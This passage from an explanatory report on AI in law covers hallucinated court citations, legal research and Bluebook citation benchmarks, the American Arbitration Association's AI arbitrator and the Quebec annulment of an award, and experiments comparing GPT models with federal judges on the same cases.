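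Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. An invented case is easy to expose, but a slightly wrong account of a real one may go unnoticed. If errors are shifting from the first kind to the second, the number of recorded cases will fall faster than the number of errors.

Tests of research tools avoid this difficulty because the testers know the answers in advance. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in an earlier generation of research systems with retrieval. In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) put 200 questions about U.S. law to ChatGPT, three specialised legal products and a control group of lawyers. LawNext's *Vals AI's latest benchmark finds legal and general AI now outperform lawyers* (2025)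 reports that all four products beat the lawyers and scored within four points of one another. Alexi, which makes one of the products, says its product was 80% accurate and the lawyers were 71% accurate.

This result is striking but incomplete. The market leaders did not take part, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out, and the products tested struggled with questions that covered several jurisdictions. Harder tests also produce lower scores. The best agent in Drozdov and colleagues' test fell short on more than half of the questions, although the test included no lawyers for comparison. Hicks describes another 2026 test, by Harvey, in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

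### The *Bluebook* test

In April 2025 a lawyer at the large firm Latham & Watkins asked a chatbot to format a citation for a source she had already found. She gave it the correct title, the year and a link, but it returned the wrong title and authors. The incorrect citation appeared in an expert's court declaration, made under penalty of perjury.

*Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (Dahl and Martínez, 2026) starts from this mistake. The *Bluebook* is the standard American manual of legal citation, with more than 500 pages of rules. Dahl and Martínez wrote 2,058 test queries, of which 914 asked for a complete citation and the rest for a missing fragment of one. About half came from legal-writing textbooks and follow the style for court documents. The others came from footnotes in the *Harvard Law Review* and follow the more elaborate academic style. Each of the 914 complete-citation queries supplied all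 the facts, so the model only had to format them. For example, one query gives the full names of the parties in *Kelo v. City of New London*, the court, the year, the volume and the page.

An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expert answer exactly, including italics and small capitals. The six models got an average of 42.6% of full citations right, ranging from 22.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 51.3% for Claude Opus 5.

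| Model | Court-document style | Law-review style |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.3% | 18.1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63.6% | 34.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 63.2% | 24.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 62.9% | 30.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.5% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.5% | 16.0% |

The models did best when they only had to shorten an existing case citation (71.5%) and worst on statutes from electronic databases (6.6%), whose citations must specify the legislative session through which the text is current. Some errors changed a citation's meaning. One answer labeled Kentucky's highest court as an intermediate one, because the model did not account for a 1976 change in which court the name referred to. Another included a made-up page reference for an unpublished decision. A third left out the words "on other grounds" after a reversal, which makes a decision look discredited on a point that the higher court did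 not address. Dahl and Martínez say that errors this serious were rare.

The researchers call the *Bluebook* a favourable test for automation because its rules are explicit, public and all in one book, the work is repetitive, and anyone with an answer key can mark it. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the relevant pages of the manual raised its score from 42.2% to 63.1%. They argue that if a model still fails more than a third of the time under these conditions, nobody should assume that routine legal work in general is solved.

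The argument is sound as a warning, but the scores make the models look worse than a practising lawyer would find them. Many of the errors in the law-review half were typographical. With reasoning on, GPT-5.6 Sol got 25.3% of those citations right, or 64.5% ignoring typeface, and missing small capitals would mislead few judges. Dahl and Martínez ran the main test with reasoning off, but on the one model where they tried it, reasoning added only about five points overall. Models newer than the six they tested may do better.

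In 2025, five law reviews gave OpenAI's o3, or in one case GPT-5, the citation exam they use to choose student editors. At four of the five, the model scored below every successful candidate. It ranked last of 119 at one school, but near the middle of all applicants at two others (131st of 291 and 44th of 85).

Dahl and Martínez got their most useful result by dividing the work between a language model and an ordinary program. The model only picked out the facts (names, volume, page, court, year) and put them in labelled fields. The program, with the *Bluebook*'s rules written into its code, then assembled the citation. Average accuracy rose to 75.0%, and to 85.5% with Claude Opus 5. Given clean facts, the program alone got 98.2% of 228 new citations right.

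Low discretion meant that a programmer could write the task down as instructions, which was Remus and Levy's condition for automation in 2017, but it did not mean that a language model would follow those instructions reliably. In the Vals results, AI products beat lawyers at answering research questions, which takes some judgment, while models of a later generation got most citations wrong in a task that takes almost no judgment. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the gradient, though the contrast is only suggestive because the two tests used different standards.

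### Who answers for a citation

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs, files or later relies on a court paper certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. The requirement covers even the easy parts of the work, and Rule 26(g) sets a similar one for discovery responses.

A lawyer cannot pass this duty to a tool, because the rule requires a person's knowledge and inquiry and a court cannot fine a program or take away its licence. Trusting a colleague does not satisfy the duty either. LoDuca had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and asked him nothing about the cases. Judges do consider circumstances when they choose a penalty. In a Delaware case that Law360 covered in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers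 had broken conduct rules but sanctioned only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

Appeals courts have their own powers to sanction lawyers. In *Fletcher*, Elrod fined the lawyer $2,500 under an appellate rule about conduct "unbecoming a member of the bar" and the court's inherent authority. The court had earlier considered making lawyers certify that a human had checked any AI-generated text, but dropped the idea after many commenters replied that the rules already required accuracy. At least one state, however, has a new requirement, quoted by UNC Law Library, that filings verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

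A signature identifies who will be held responsible for a mistake, but it doesn't show that the person checked the document. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* describes documents that a licensed lawyer had signed but that reflected no lawyer's analysis of the case. A court can check in seconds whether a cited case exists, but proving that nobody thought about the argument is much harder.

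### What checking costs

A lawyer filing a brief has to check every citation, because one invented case may be enough for a penalty. Even if a tool gets each citation right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, about a quarter of briefs with 30 citations will contain at least one error. Document reviewers, by contrast, can check a sample of documents and accept a known error rate for the rest.

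Confirming that the cases exist is quick. The non-profit Free Law Project, which published Hicks's guide, offers software that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million on file. Reading the cases takes longer. Suppose the brief would take twelve hours by hand, including five spent reading the cited cases at ten minutes each. A tool that drafts it in minutes would save at most seven hours, because the lawyer still has to read the cases. If a third of them turn out not to support the argument, she must find others and rewrite, and the saving may disappear.

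The time saved by using a language model disappears sooner for formatting, because checking a citation against the *Bluebook* means applying the same rules as writing one. When Claude Opus 5 got a citation wrong, correcting it took an average of 21 single-character changes. A lawyer who uses Dahl and Martínez's program needs to check little more than the facts entered into it.

A lawyer's knowledge also affects how hard it is to check AI output. *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* argues that users can recover from an AI error only if they notice that the system made a consequential choice and know enough to judge it. Schwartz had always practised in state courts, and his lawyers said he was "completely unfamiliar" with the federal bankruptcy question he was researching. He turned to ChatGPT because his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases,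 so he used it where he was least able to judge the result.

People without lawyers face the same problem, and Rule 11 covers them too. A tenant defending herself in federal court could use a free lookup to confirm that a case exists, but she might still not know whether it helps her.

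## The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

In arbitration, people in a dispute agree to have it settled by a private decision-maker, the arbitrator, instead of a court. The arbitrator's decision, called an award, binds them, and a court will usually enforce it without reviewing whether it was right.

Rule 11 binds everyone who files a paper in an American federal court, but people who arbitrate can choose their decision-maker and much of the procedure. That choice gives automation a justification that it lacks in court. If two companies prefer a quick decision from a machine to a slow one from a retired judge, it isn't obvious that anyone else should object.

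Evans (2026) points out in *The Silicon Arbiter* that two people can settle a dispute by flipping a coin, and they need no law if both honour the result. If the loser refuses to pay, a judge has to decide whether what they agreed to counts as arbitration.

### One case through the system

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers arbitrations, launched its AI arbitrator on November 3, 2025. According to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the system handles construction disputes between two parties who rely on documents alone. Both parties must agree to use it; otherwise, the case follows the AAA's ordinary procedure.

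Suppose a flooring company says that a building contractor owes it $60,000. The contractor replies that the boards have lifted and claims $20,000 for repairs. Each side uploads its arguments and evidence to an online platform. According to Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, the software then picks out the claims, arranges the submissions into a narrative and proposes a checklist for finding conflicts of interest, which the parties review.

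The parties also see the software's summary of the case and can correct it. The flooring company might notice that the summary describes its email about "the delay" as an admission of late work, when the email was about the contractor's late delivery. A human arbitrator reads the summary and the parties' comments before confirming the structure of the award, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The software drafts the award. The arbitrator, trained by the association to review such drafts, revises it where necessary and signs it.

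Gowling WLG reports that the association trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards and refined it with construction practitioners, arbitrators from its own panel and the consultancy McKinsey. These awards show how arbitrators usually resolve such disputes, but not whether they were right. Some presumably contain legal mistakes, since courts rarely correct them. Gorer adds that awards are often confidential, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the sample favours one side of the industry.

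The association estimates that the system takes 20 to 25% less time than ordinary documents-only arbitration and costs 35 to 45% less. According to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration*, the association also projects that a typical low-value case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. Comparing the low ends of those ranges gives a time saving of 50%, and comparing the high ends gives 40%, about twice the association's estimate.

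Neither estimate was based on real awards. Quinn Emanuel reports that the system had issued none by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. By comparison, people filed 580,000 cases of all kinds with the American Arbitration Association in 2025, according to its *The World's Leading Provider of Dispute Solutions*. No later count of AI-drafted awards appears to be public, nor does any figure for how often arbitrators revise the drafts.

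The association is expanding the system anyway. In spring 2026, Dechert expected it to add other types of dispute later that year and to release a simulator in June that would also cover commercial disputes. The simulator gives one party a non-binding forecast based on that party's own submission. The association hopes that people who try it will be more willing to use the AI arbitrator in a real dispute.

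### Why construction came first

The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* answers "Not yet" to the question of whether the system suits complex or subjective cases. The association says that starting with a narrow type of case let it test the system's accuracy and oversight.

Construction disputes without witnesses suit software because the evidence consists largely of invoices, contracts and photographs, and similar arguments recur. The arbitrator also doesn't have to decide whether a witness is lying, which removes most of the relational judgment from the job.

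The low value of the cases matters too, because an arbitrator's fee can consume a good part of a small claim. In *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, a paper promoting a rival system, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) imagine an unusually efficient arbitrator who charges $500 an hour and spends 21 hours on a case. That comes to $10,500, or 14% of a $75,000 claim, before lawyers' fees. Smaller companies and people without lawyers account for nearly 40% of the American Arbitration Association's commercial and construction cases, according to its *Faster. Better. Smarter*. They have the most to gain from a cheaper process, but Gorer worries that their cases will go to the AI while large companies still get a person's full attention.

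Cases decided without witnesses still require normative judgment. If the flooring contract calls for "workmanlike" installation, somebody has to decide whether a few lifted boards in a damp building breach it. Past awards show only how other arbitrators judged similarly vague terms.

### How much help an arbitrator may have

Courts faced the question of who really wrote an award long before language models existed. In 1999 Peter Reynolds, a South African lawyer with about forty years' experience, arbitrated a dispute over the sale of a pharmaceutical benefits business. He rejected the sellers' claim for about 4 million rand in interest. The sellers then worked out from his bill that his trainee assistant, Dario Milo, had written the first draft of the award.

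The sellers asked the courts to set the award aside. In *Total Support Management (Pty) Ltd and Another v Diversified Health Systems* (2002), Judge Smalberger of South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal held that an arbitrator may use an assistant but may not hand over the decision. The test was "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues", and Reynolds met it. The parties had agreed to pay for an assistant. Reynolds had told Milo his views on the issues and the result before Milo began to write, and he spent 15 hours considering, discussing and rewriting the draft.

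The Quebec Superior Court reached the opposite result in 2026. Osman, a supported-housing operator, claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health authority for places it had kept available. Its contract required written notice of a dispute within 90 days, but Osman gave notice nearly three years after the authority refused to pay. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim as late. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* reports that his analysis cited three court cases, an academic article and an arbitral award, none of which existed, as well as a real labour decision that did not support his point.

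In the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan annulled Jeanniot's award. He accepted that Quebec's code does not list the use of AI as a ground for annulment, and that decision-makers may use clerks, researchers and help with citations. But the parties had chosen Jeanniot from a list of ten names and were entitled to a decision he made himself. Because the only authorities supporting Jeanniot's own analysis were false, Sheehan concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to review the result. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment of an award for AI-generated reasoning.

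Reynolds's award survived although it contained a serious mistake. He had treated a disputed point as agreed, and Smalberger thought that without this mistake Reynolds would presumably have rejected the buyer's defence to 1.8 million rand of the interest. Jeanniot's conclusion was at least defensible, since Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar notice requirement. Neither court could annul an award merely because it was wrong in law. It mattered more whether the chosen person had decided the case, so a more accurate machine would not by itself satisfy the test.

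Sheehan's reasoning has a gap, however. The invented cases show that Jeanniot did not check his sources, but they don't show who decided the outcome. Jeanniot could have decided against Osman himself and then asked a chatbot for support, much as Schwartz did in *Mata*. Sheehan needed only to find delegation more likely than not, and he stressed that false citations or AI drafting would not invalidate every award. It may be more troubling if an arbitrator lets a better tool decide everything and cites only real cases, because a court may then find no evidence of the delegation.

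Arbitral institutions have tried to set a similar limit in advance. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, the Stockholm and Vienna institutions and China's main international arbitration commission have issued guidelines on AI (Mayer Brown, 2025). The AAA has also issued guidance for arbitrators, quoted by Evans, under which AI "shall not replace the arbitrator's analysis of the facts, law, and evidence". That is hard to apply to a product in which software produces the first analysis. California is a step closer to becoming the first state to ban arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*.

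### Deciding or endorsing

The association describes its arbitrators as the decision-makers, and they have full power to rewrite a draft, but they may not use that power. Reynolds formed a view before having an assistant write it up, whereas in the workflow that Gorer describes, the software drafts an award before the arbitrator reviews it. Gorer fears that automation bias will turn arbitrators into reviewers who approve reasoning after the fact.

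Writing can also change a decision. Sheehan quotes Quebec's Court of Appeal on a common experience among people who judge, which is trying to write reasons for a first impression and discovering that it was wrong. An arbitrator who starts from a fluent draft may never have that experience. Yet writing is an obvious place to save money, since drafting takes 10 of the 21 hours in Gandall and colleagues' imaginary case.

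Data on how often arbitrators revise the AI's drafts would help to show what they are doing, particularly if it separated changes to the result from changes to the wording. The data would still be hard to interpret, because if arbitrators changed the winner in only 2% of cases, the drafts might be excellent or the arbitrators might be inattentive.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could give several dozen arbitrators the same flooring file, half with a draft award favoring the flooring company and half with an equally good draft favoring the contractor. If most arbitrators signed whichever draft they received, the software would in effect be deciding the case. A third group, given no draft, would show what arbitrators conclude on their own, and errors planted in the drafts would show how closely arbitrators read them.

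Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* suggests that users track speed, fees, the quality of awards and later challenges to them. These are sensible measures for a customer, but an award could be quick, cheap and unchallenged even if nobody had thought about it.

The parties' consent can change what an arbitrator may delegate. The South African court said that an arbitrator must do the work alone "unless the parties agree otherwise", but that an assistant may in no circumstances take over the decision. Milo, now a partner at a law firm, returned to his old case in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (2026). He argues that parties who give informed consent can allow AI a larger role in arbitration than a judge could in court. On that view, an arbitrator may rely on a draft the parties asked for, provided the final judgment is the arbitrator's own.

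### Arbitrus and the case for no arbitrator

Gandall and colleagues want to go further. Their company, Fortuna Arbitration, launched Arbitrus in early 2025 and claimed that it could fully replace human arbitrators. LawNext's *Is Arbitrus.ai the First True AI Judge* (2025) reports that the company promised a decision within 72 hours for $10,000, compared with an average cost that it put at $100,000.

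The company tested the system on 100 invented disputes and reported no hallucinations, no incomplete answers and two ungrounded sources. Those counts do not measure whether the right side won. In one sample opinion, about a health insurer that refused a claim, the conclusion is that the refusal "may not be entirely justified", which leaves it unclear who has to pay. According to the paper, separate machine-learning models, not the language model, determine the winner, so the written reasons may have little to do with how the system reached its result.

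The legal argument rests on the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925. Section 2 makes agreements to arbitrate "valid, irrevocable, and enforceable" unless there is a ground for revoking any contract, such as unconscionability, which covers grossly unfair terms. Gandall and colleagues argue that an arbitration clause fails this test only if the arbitrator is not neutral, and they think software is more neutral than a person. A human arbitrator knows that a company that keeps losing will take its business elsewhere. They argue that software has no such incentive to favour the company, and that anyone who programmed it to do so would leave evidence in the code.

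Evans accepts for the sake of argument that the parties' agreement is valid, but says a court could not enforce the result. The Act lets courts confirm an award made in an arbitration, and he argues that Congress used "arbitrator" as the word was understood in 1925. A leading law dictionary of the time defined an arbitrator as "a private, disinterested person". The Act also allows arbitrators to summon witnesses to "attend before them", wording that fits a person better than a program.

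Evans's other main argument concerns section 10, which lists the grounds for cancelling an award, including corruption, evident partiality and misconduct. He says these are human failings, so a program trained on skewed data could disadvantage a whole class of claimants without being partial in the legal sense, and the loser would have no remedy. He calls this the "vacatur gap", from the legal term for cancelling an award. Gandall and colleagues see a machine's inability to take a bribe as an advantage, but Evans sees it as a reason the existing safeguards would not work.

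The gap may be narrower than Evans suggests. Section 10 also covers awards "procured by corruption, fraud, or undue means", which would seem to include an award obtained through a company's secret tampering with the software, whether or not software can be corrupt. His argument from the word "arbitrator" is harder to answer, because section 2 protects an agreement to arbitrate without defining who can be an arbitrator. Evans also notes that Portugal and the Netherlands expressly require a natural person. KJK's *AAA ICDR® Introduces an AI Arbitrator* (2026) describes enforceability as largely untested even for the association's system, in which a person signs the award. Anyone who buys a purely automated award takes a larger risk. The Arbitrus paper itself mentions a "final human reviewer" in a footnote about security.

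Both systems depend on consent, but parties may have little choice about giving it. Horton (2024) predicts that AI adjudication will flourish in forced arbitration, where companies require arbitration in contracts that customers or workers have little power to change. The AAA's system is voluntary, but Quinn Emanuel notes that the parties may agree to it in advance. A small flooring company could agree to an AI-drafted award by signing the contractor's standard terms, months before any dispute arises.

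Asking both sides to consent again once a dispute has begun would make their consent more meaningful. It would probably also send fewer cases to the AI arbitrator, since a contractor who owes $60,000 has little reason to agree to a process that would order payment sooner.

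## Experiments that gave AI models and federal judges the same cases

It is hard to tell from a signed award how much of the decision came from software. People and machines are easier to compare when they work separately on the same case. Two researchers have done this for judges by giving AI models two cases that other scholars had written for experiments on U.S. federal judges.

Both experiments bear on an old argument about how judges decide cases. Formalists think a judge should apply legal rules and precedents (earlier decisions on the same point) to the facts, whoever the parties are. Legal realists think judges also respond to morality, policy and their own preferences, and many think judges sometimes should. Most judges fall somewhere in between.

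### A war-crimes appeal

Momčilo Perišić, the head of Yugoslavia's army, supplied Serb forces in Bosnia that attacked Muslim civilians. An international tribunal convicted him of aiding and abetting their crimes. Its Appeals Chamber reversed the conviction because prosecutors had not shown that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn turned this appeal into an experiment, published in 2016, in which 31 federal judges decided whether to affirm the conviction. Some judges received a precedent that required specific direction, which favoured reversal, and the others received one that did not. The defendant was also either Ante Horvat, a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal. A formalist judge should respond to the precedent and ignore the defendant's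 later behaviour.

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, a study they first circulated in January 2025, gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o. They ran each of the four versions 25 times. The trial judgment was too long for the model, at about 164,000 words, so it worked from its own summaries of the judgment and the precedent. The differences that Posner and Saran report imply the following rates of affirming the conviction, including those of 91 law students whom Spamann and Klöhn tested later:

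| Precedent favours | Defendant | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |

Precedent affected the model's decisions by a statistically significant amount, but sympathy for the defendant did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, affirming 56% of the sympathetic defendant's convictions and 93% of the unsympathetic defendant's, and precedent had no significant effect on their decisions.

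Calling GPT-4o a formalist overstates how closely it followed precedent, though. It followed precedent more than the judges did, but the judges followed it little, and the students responded to it more strongly than the model. GPT-4o still upheld about three quarters of the convictions when the precedent favoured reversal. Affirming was not necessarily a mistake, because the precedent was only persuasive and judges could lawfully depart from it.

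The judges' results are also uncertain, since only about eight judges decided each version. They affirmed the sympathetic defendant's conviction twice as often when precedent favoured him as when it went against him, which neither formalism nor realism would predict. The label "irrelevant" is also disputable, since a judge might, as Posner and Saran concede, take remorse as a sign that the defendant had lacked a guilty mind. One defendant was a Croat and the other a Serb, so the judges may have been responding partly to nationality.

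A reader could not have learned any of this from the written reasons, in which no judge mentioned sympathy. GPT-4o cited precedent in 99% of its explanations, and the judges did so in 61% of theirs. Three judges reversed the conviction even though their reasons supported affirming it, while the model's decision always matched its explanation.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the federal judges, but none of their prompts made it reproduce the judges' pattern. They told it that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should too, but it mentioned Horvat's reconciliation work only to dismiss it. When they asked how 25 federal judges would vote, it predicted 18 votes to affirm in three versions and 17 in the fourth. They also had it read *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, Lon Fuller's 1949 story about five judges who disagree over trapped cavers who ate a companion.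 GPT-4o could work out roughly how each of Fuller's judges would decide the war-crimes appeal, so it could describe realist judging.

### A car accident and a damages cap

The second experiment used a more ordinary problem for an American judge than a war-crimes appeal. Klerman and Spamann (2022) had given the same problem to 61 federal judges in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*. In the problem, Beatrice Parker is badly hurt in a crash while her friend Gary Rodgers is driving. A court values her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. She would receive the full amount under Nebraska law, but Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000. The judge has to choose which state's law applies.

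The answer depends on where she sues. Under Wyoming's rule, the court applies the law of the place where the accident happened. Under South Dakota's more flexible standard, it applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both friends lived, which was never the state where the accident happened. They created eight versions of the case by varying the court, the location of the accident and which friend seemed more deserving. For example, a person might be a paramedic in one version and a drug dealer in another.

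Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 the same papers 200 times, 25 for each version. The model reached the expected answer every time, and the judges did so 52% of the time. The judges' results in each version follow from the differences in the paper:

| Court | Law counted as correct | Judges correct, sympathetic plaintiff | Judges correct, sympathetic defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
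| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska, no cap | 100% | 75% |
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas, cap | 33% | 100% |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska, no cap | 54% | 75% |
| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas, cap | 18% | 33% |

The judges' rate of 52% is low partly because more of them happened to receive the versions that judges found difficult. It rises to 61% if each version counts equally. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 showed a significant sympathy effect overall, and the groups were tiny, so the large gap in the second row is only weak evidence that judges favoured the more sympathetic party.

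The 200 runs are also closer to asking one judge the same questions repeatedly than to asking 200 judges, as Posner and Saran accept. The runs therefore show how consistent GPT-5 is on this problem, but little about how it would handle others. When Posner and Saran repeated the test after telling the model that it was in an experiment, it again got every answer right.

Other models varied widely:

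| Model | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

A model can be consistent without being accurate. GPT-4.1 was right in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run, apparently because it always chose the law of the state where the friends lived.

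### Error or permitted discretion

A judge in Wyoming can offer little justification for rejecting the law of the place of the accident. The law in South Dakota is less clear. Its test comes from the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws*, an influential summary of American law. A comment in the Restatement says only that the state where both parties live "would seem" likely to have the most significant relationship. Courts must also consider where the injury and the conduct that caused it occurred. The South Dakota Supreme Court had applied the law of the parties' shared home state in two decisions, but one party argued in its brief that those cases were different because their events were spread over several states.

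One judge in the experiment applied Kansas law although both friends had lived in Nebraska. The judge noted that the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had all been in Kansas, and doubted that the friends' shared home state mattered much. This argument is respectable under a vague standard, but it counted as an error in the experiment. Posner and Saran doubted that this scoring was right but kept it for comparison.

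The Wyoming half is therefore the better test of whether judges get the law wrong. Judges were right about 77% of the time in Wyoming, counting its four versions equally, compared with 45% in South Dakota. GPT-5's advantage was about 23 percentage points where the law was clear, roughly half of what the headline figures suggest. The difference between the two states is also uncertain, since Klerman and Spamann found "at best weak evidence" that the rule constrained judges more than the standard did.

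Some of the judges' departures were probably mistakes, such as misreading which state Parker lived in. Others may reflect dislike of the cap, which the judges applied in 31% of cases although the expected answer required it in 46%. The shortfall was 8 percentage points under Wyoming's rule and 17 under South Dakota's looser standard, as one would expect if judges used the looser standard to give Parker full compensation. But the two states' tests also point to different places, so judges who thought the law of the accident site should govern would have made more errors under South Dakota's standard too.

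Like the judges, GPT-4o and both Llama models tended to avoid the cap, perhaps because their training texts include many criticisms of such caps. So not every language model strictly follows the law by default.

### Consistency against attention to the person

On one reading, these results favour GPT-5, which would have given everyone in Parker's position the same answer. Parker's compensation could differ by $500,000 depending on which judge took the case, and nothing in the law justified that difference in Wyoming. People who plan their affairs or settle disputes need to know what a court will do, and a litigant who loses because of a judge's personal view of damages caps has a fair complaint.

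Realists can reply that judges are supposed to notice when a rule produces an unjust result. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps on non-economic damages. The Kansas court did so in 2019, after the federal judges had taken part in the experiment, so a judge who avoided the cap was resisting a law that was soon struck down. Yet the Kansas court relied on the constitutional right to a jury trial, a legal argument that a formalist could accept, so judges did not have to quietly ignore the cap in individual cases to get rid of it.

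The war-crimes experiment reflects less well on the judges. Horvat's conduct after the war had little bearing on whether aiding a crime requires specific direction. A judge who treated him more leniently might be showing mercy, or might only prefer people who behave well in court. Judges can usually show this kind of mercy in sentencing, but not when deciding an appeal on a point of law.

University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* covers an April 2026 lecture in which Posner pointed out that law students, like AI, apply the law rigidly. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked. His question rests on the assumption that experience made the judges better at deciding, not just more willing to follow their own views. The experiments can't show whether it did, because they had no independent measure of a good decision.

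In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman described a choice between codified justice, which applies standardised rules to everyone in the same way, and equitable justice, which leaves room for discretion in particular cases. They predicted that AI adjudication would push legal systems towards codified justice. In their account, AI may change what people expect from courts as well as who decides cases.

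A larger set of experiments suggests that a model's decisions depend heavily on how it is instructed. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three language models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, across about 50,000 decisions. The people balanced the rule against the justice of the case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice. Asking the models to consider sympathy or to predict what judges would do made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

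A court that used such a model would therefore have to decide in advance, in its instructions, how much weight to give fairness, while a human judge can decide after reading the case. The court's choice would at least be visible, whereas Parker's judges disliked caps without being told to and didn't have to say so.

NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* describes a study in which GPT-4o and two other models acted as jurors in sexual assault cases. The models were more consistent than people and less likely to convict, but they reproduced some of the same psychological biases, so a model that ignores sympathy in a legal appeal can still be biased about whom to believe.

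### Judging the result or the reasons

One way to avoid the dispute over formalism is to judge only the quality of the opinions. Volokh's 2019 article *Chief Justice Robots* proposed a Modified John Henry Test, named after the folk hero who raced a steam drill. A program and perhaps ten average professionals would do the same tasks, and a panel of experts would grade the work without knowing who had done it. If the program at least matched the human average, Volokh argued, people should accept it as a substitute, regardless of how it worked internally.

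Volokh measures the quality of opinions about law by how persuasive they are. A program that can write a convincing brief for either side could write one for each, compare them and adopt the more persuasive one. He imagines courts first using AI to draft opinions for judges. If judges consistently found the drafts persuasive enough to adopt, courts could then let the program decide cases.

Neither of Posner and Saran's experiments was a John Henry test, because no blind panel compared GPT-5's opinions with the judges'. Posner and Saran read GPT-5's opinions themselves and found all of them clear and accurate. The car accident case also shows that persuasiveness may not be a sufficient criterion. A good lawyer could write a persuasive South Dakota opinion for applying either state's law, and eloquence would be a poor basis for deciding whether Parker gets another $500,000. Promoting AI from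 drafter to judge is also risky if judges, like arbitrators, adopt drafts they have barely examined.

*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues against inferring sound judgment from persuasive writing. Readers normally trust a judge's opinion because they assume she worked from the legal materials to the conclusion. A language model can produce equally convincing prose without doing that work, so the prose is no longer good evidence that anyone did.

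In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) goes further and imagines a monster that perfectly predicts the words a good judge would write, using only statistical patterns in earlier texts. The monster orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, its only true answer is that certain words tend to follow certain other words. That might explain how the ruling came about, but it does not tell Tom why he should pay. The same monster could replace an economist who forecasts markets, because a forecast, unlike a judgment, needs no moral or legal justification. Ebrahimi Afrouzi concludes that predicting what a good judge would write is not the same as judging.

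Better models would not refute this argument, because it does not depend on AI making mistakes. It depends on the disputed premise that an AI system's output rests only on correlations, whatever reasons appear in the text. Someone could also describe a human judge's decision purely in terms of brain cells, but few people would conclude that the judge had no reasons. The war-crimes experiment raises another difficulty, because the judges' written reasons left out sympathy, which seems to have affected their decisions. If a ruling is valid only when the stated reasons are the real ones, some human rulings are invalid too. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could answer that a judge's reasons need only be of the right kind, even if they are bad or incomplete, and that the judge can still be asked to defend them.

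Posner's own doubts in the lecture are partly similar. The first is that an AI system's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. The second is that judges work within a hierarchy of courts and respond to political and social pressure, which would be hard to reproduce. The third is what he calls the paradox of the official story. Models learn from opinions in which judges present themselves as merely applying the law, so they may imitate judges' writing without learning how judges decide cases.

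The institutional obstacle seems the strongest of these, because even a program that decided exactly as judges do would have no place in the system of appointments and appeals through which the public influences its courts. The first obstacle also applies to people, on Posner's own evidence, and the third fits GPT-5 better than it fits the models that avoided the damages cap. Posner expects judges to rely on AI quietly while remaining in charge, and for cases that could go either way he prefers a "human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

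### From invented cases to real ones

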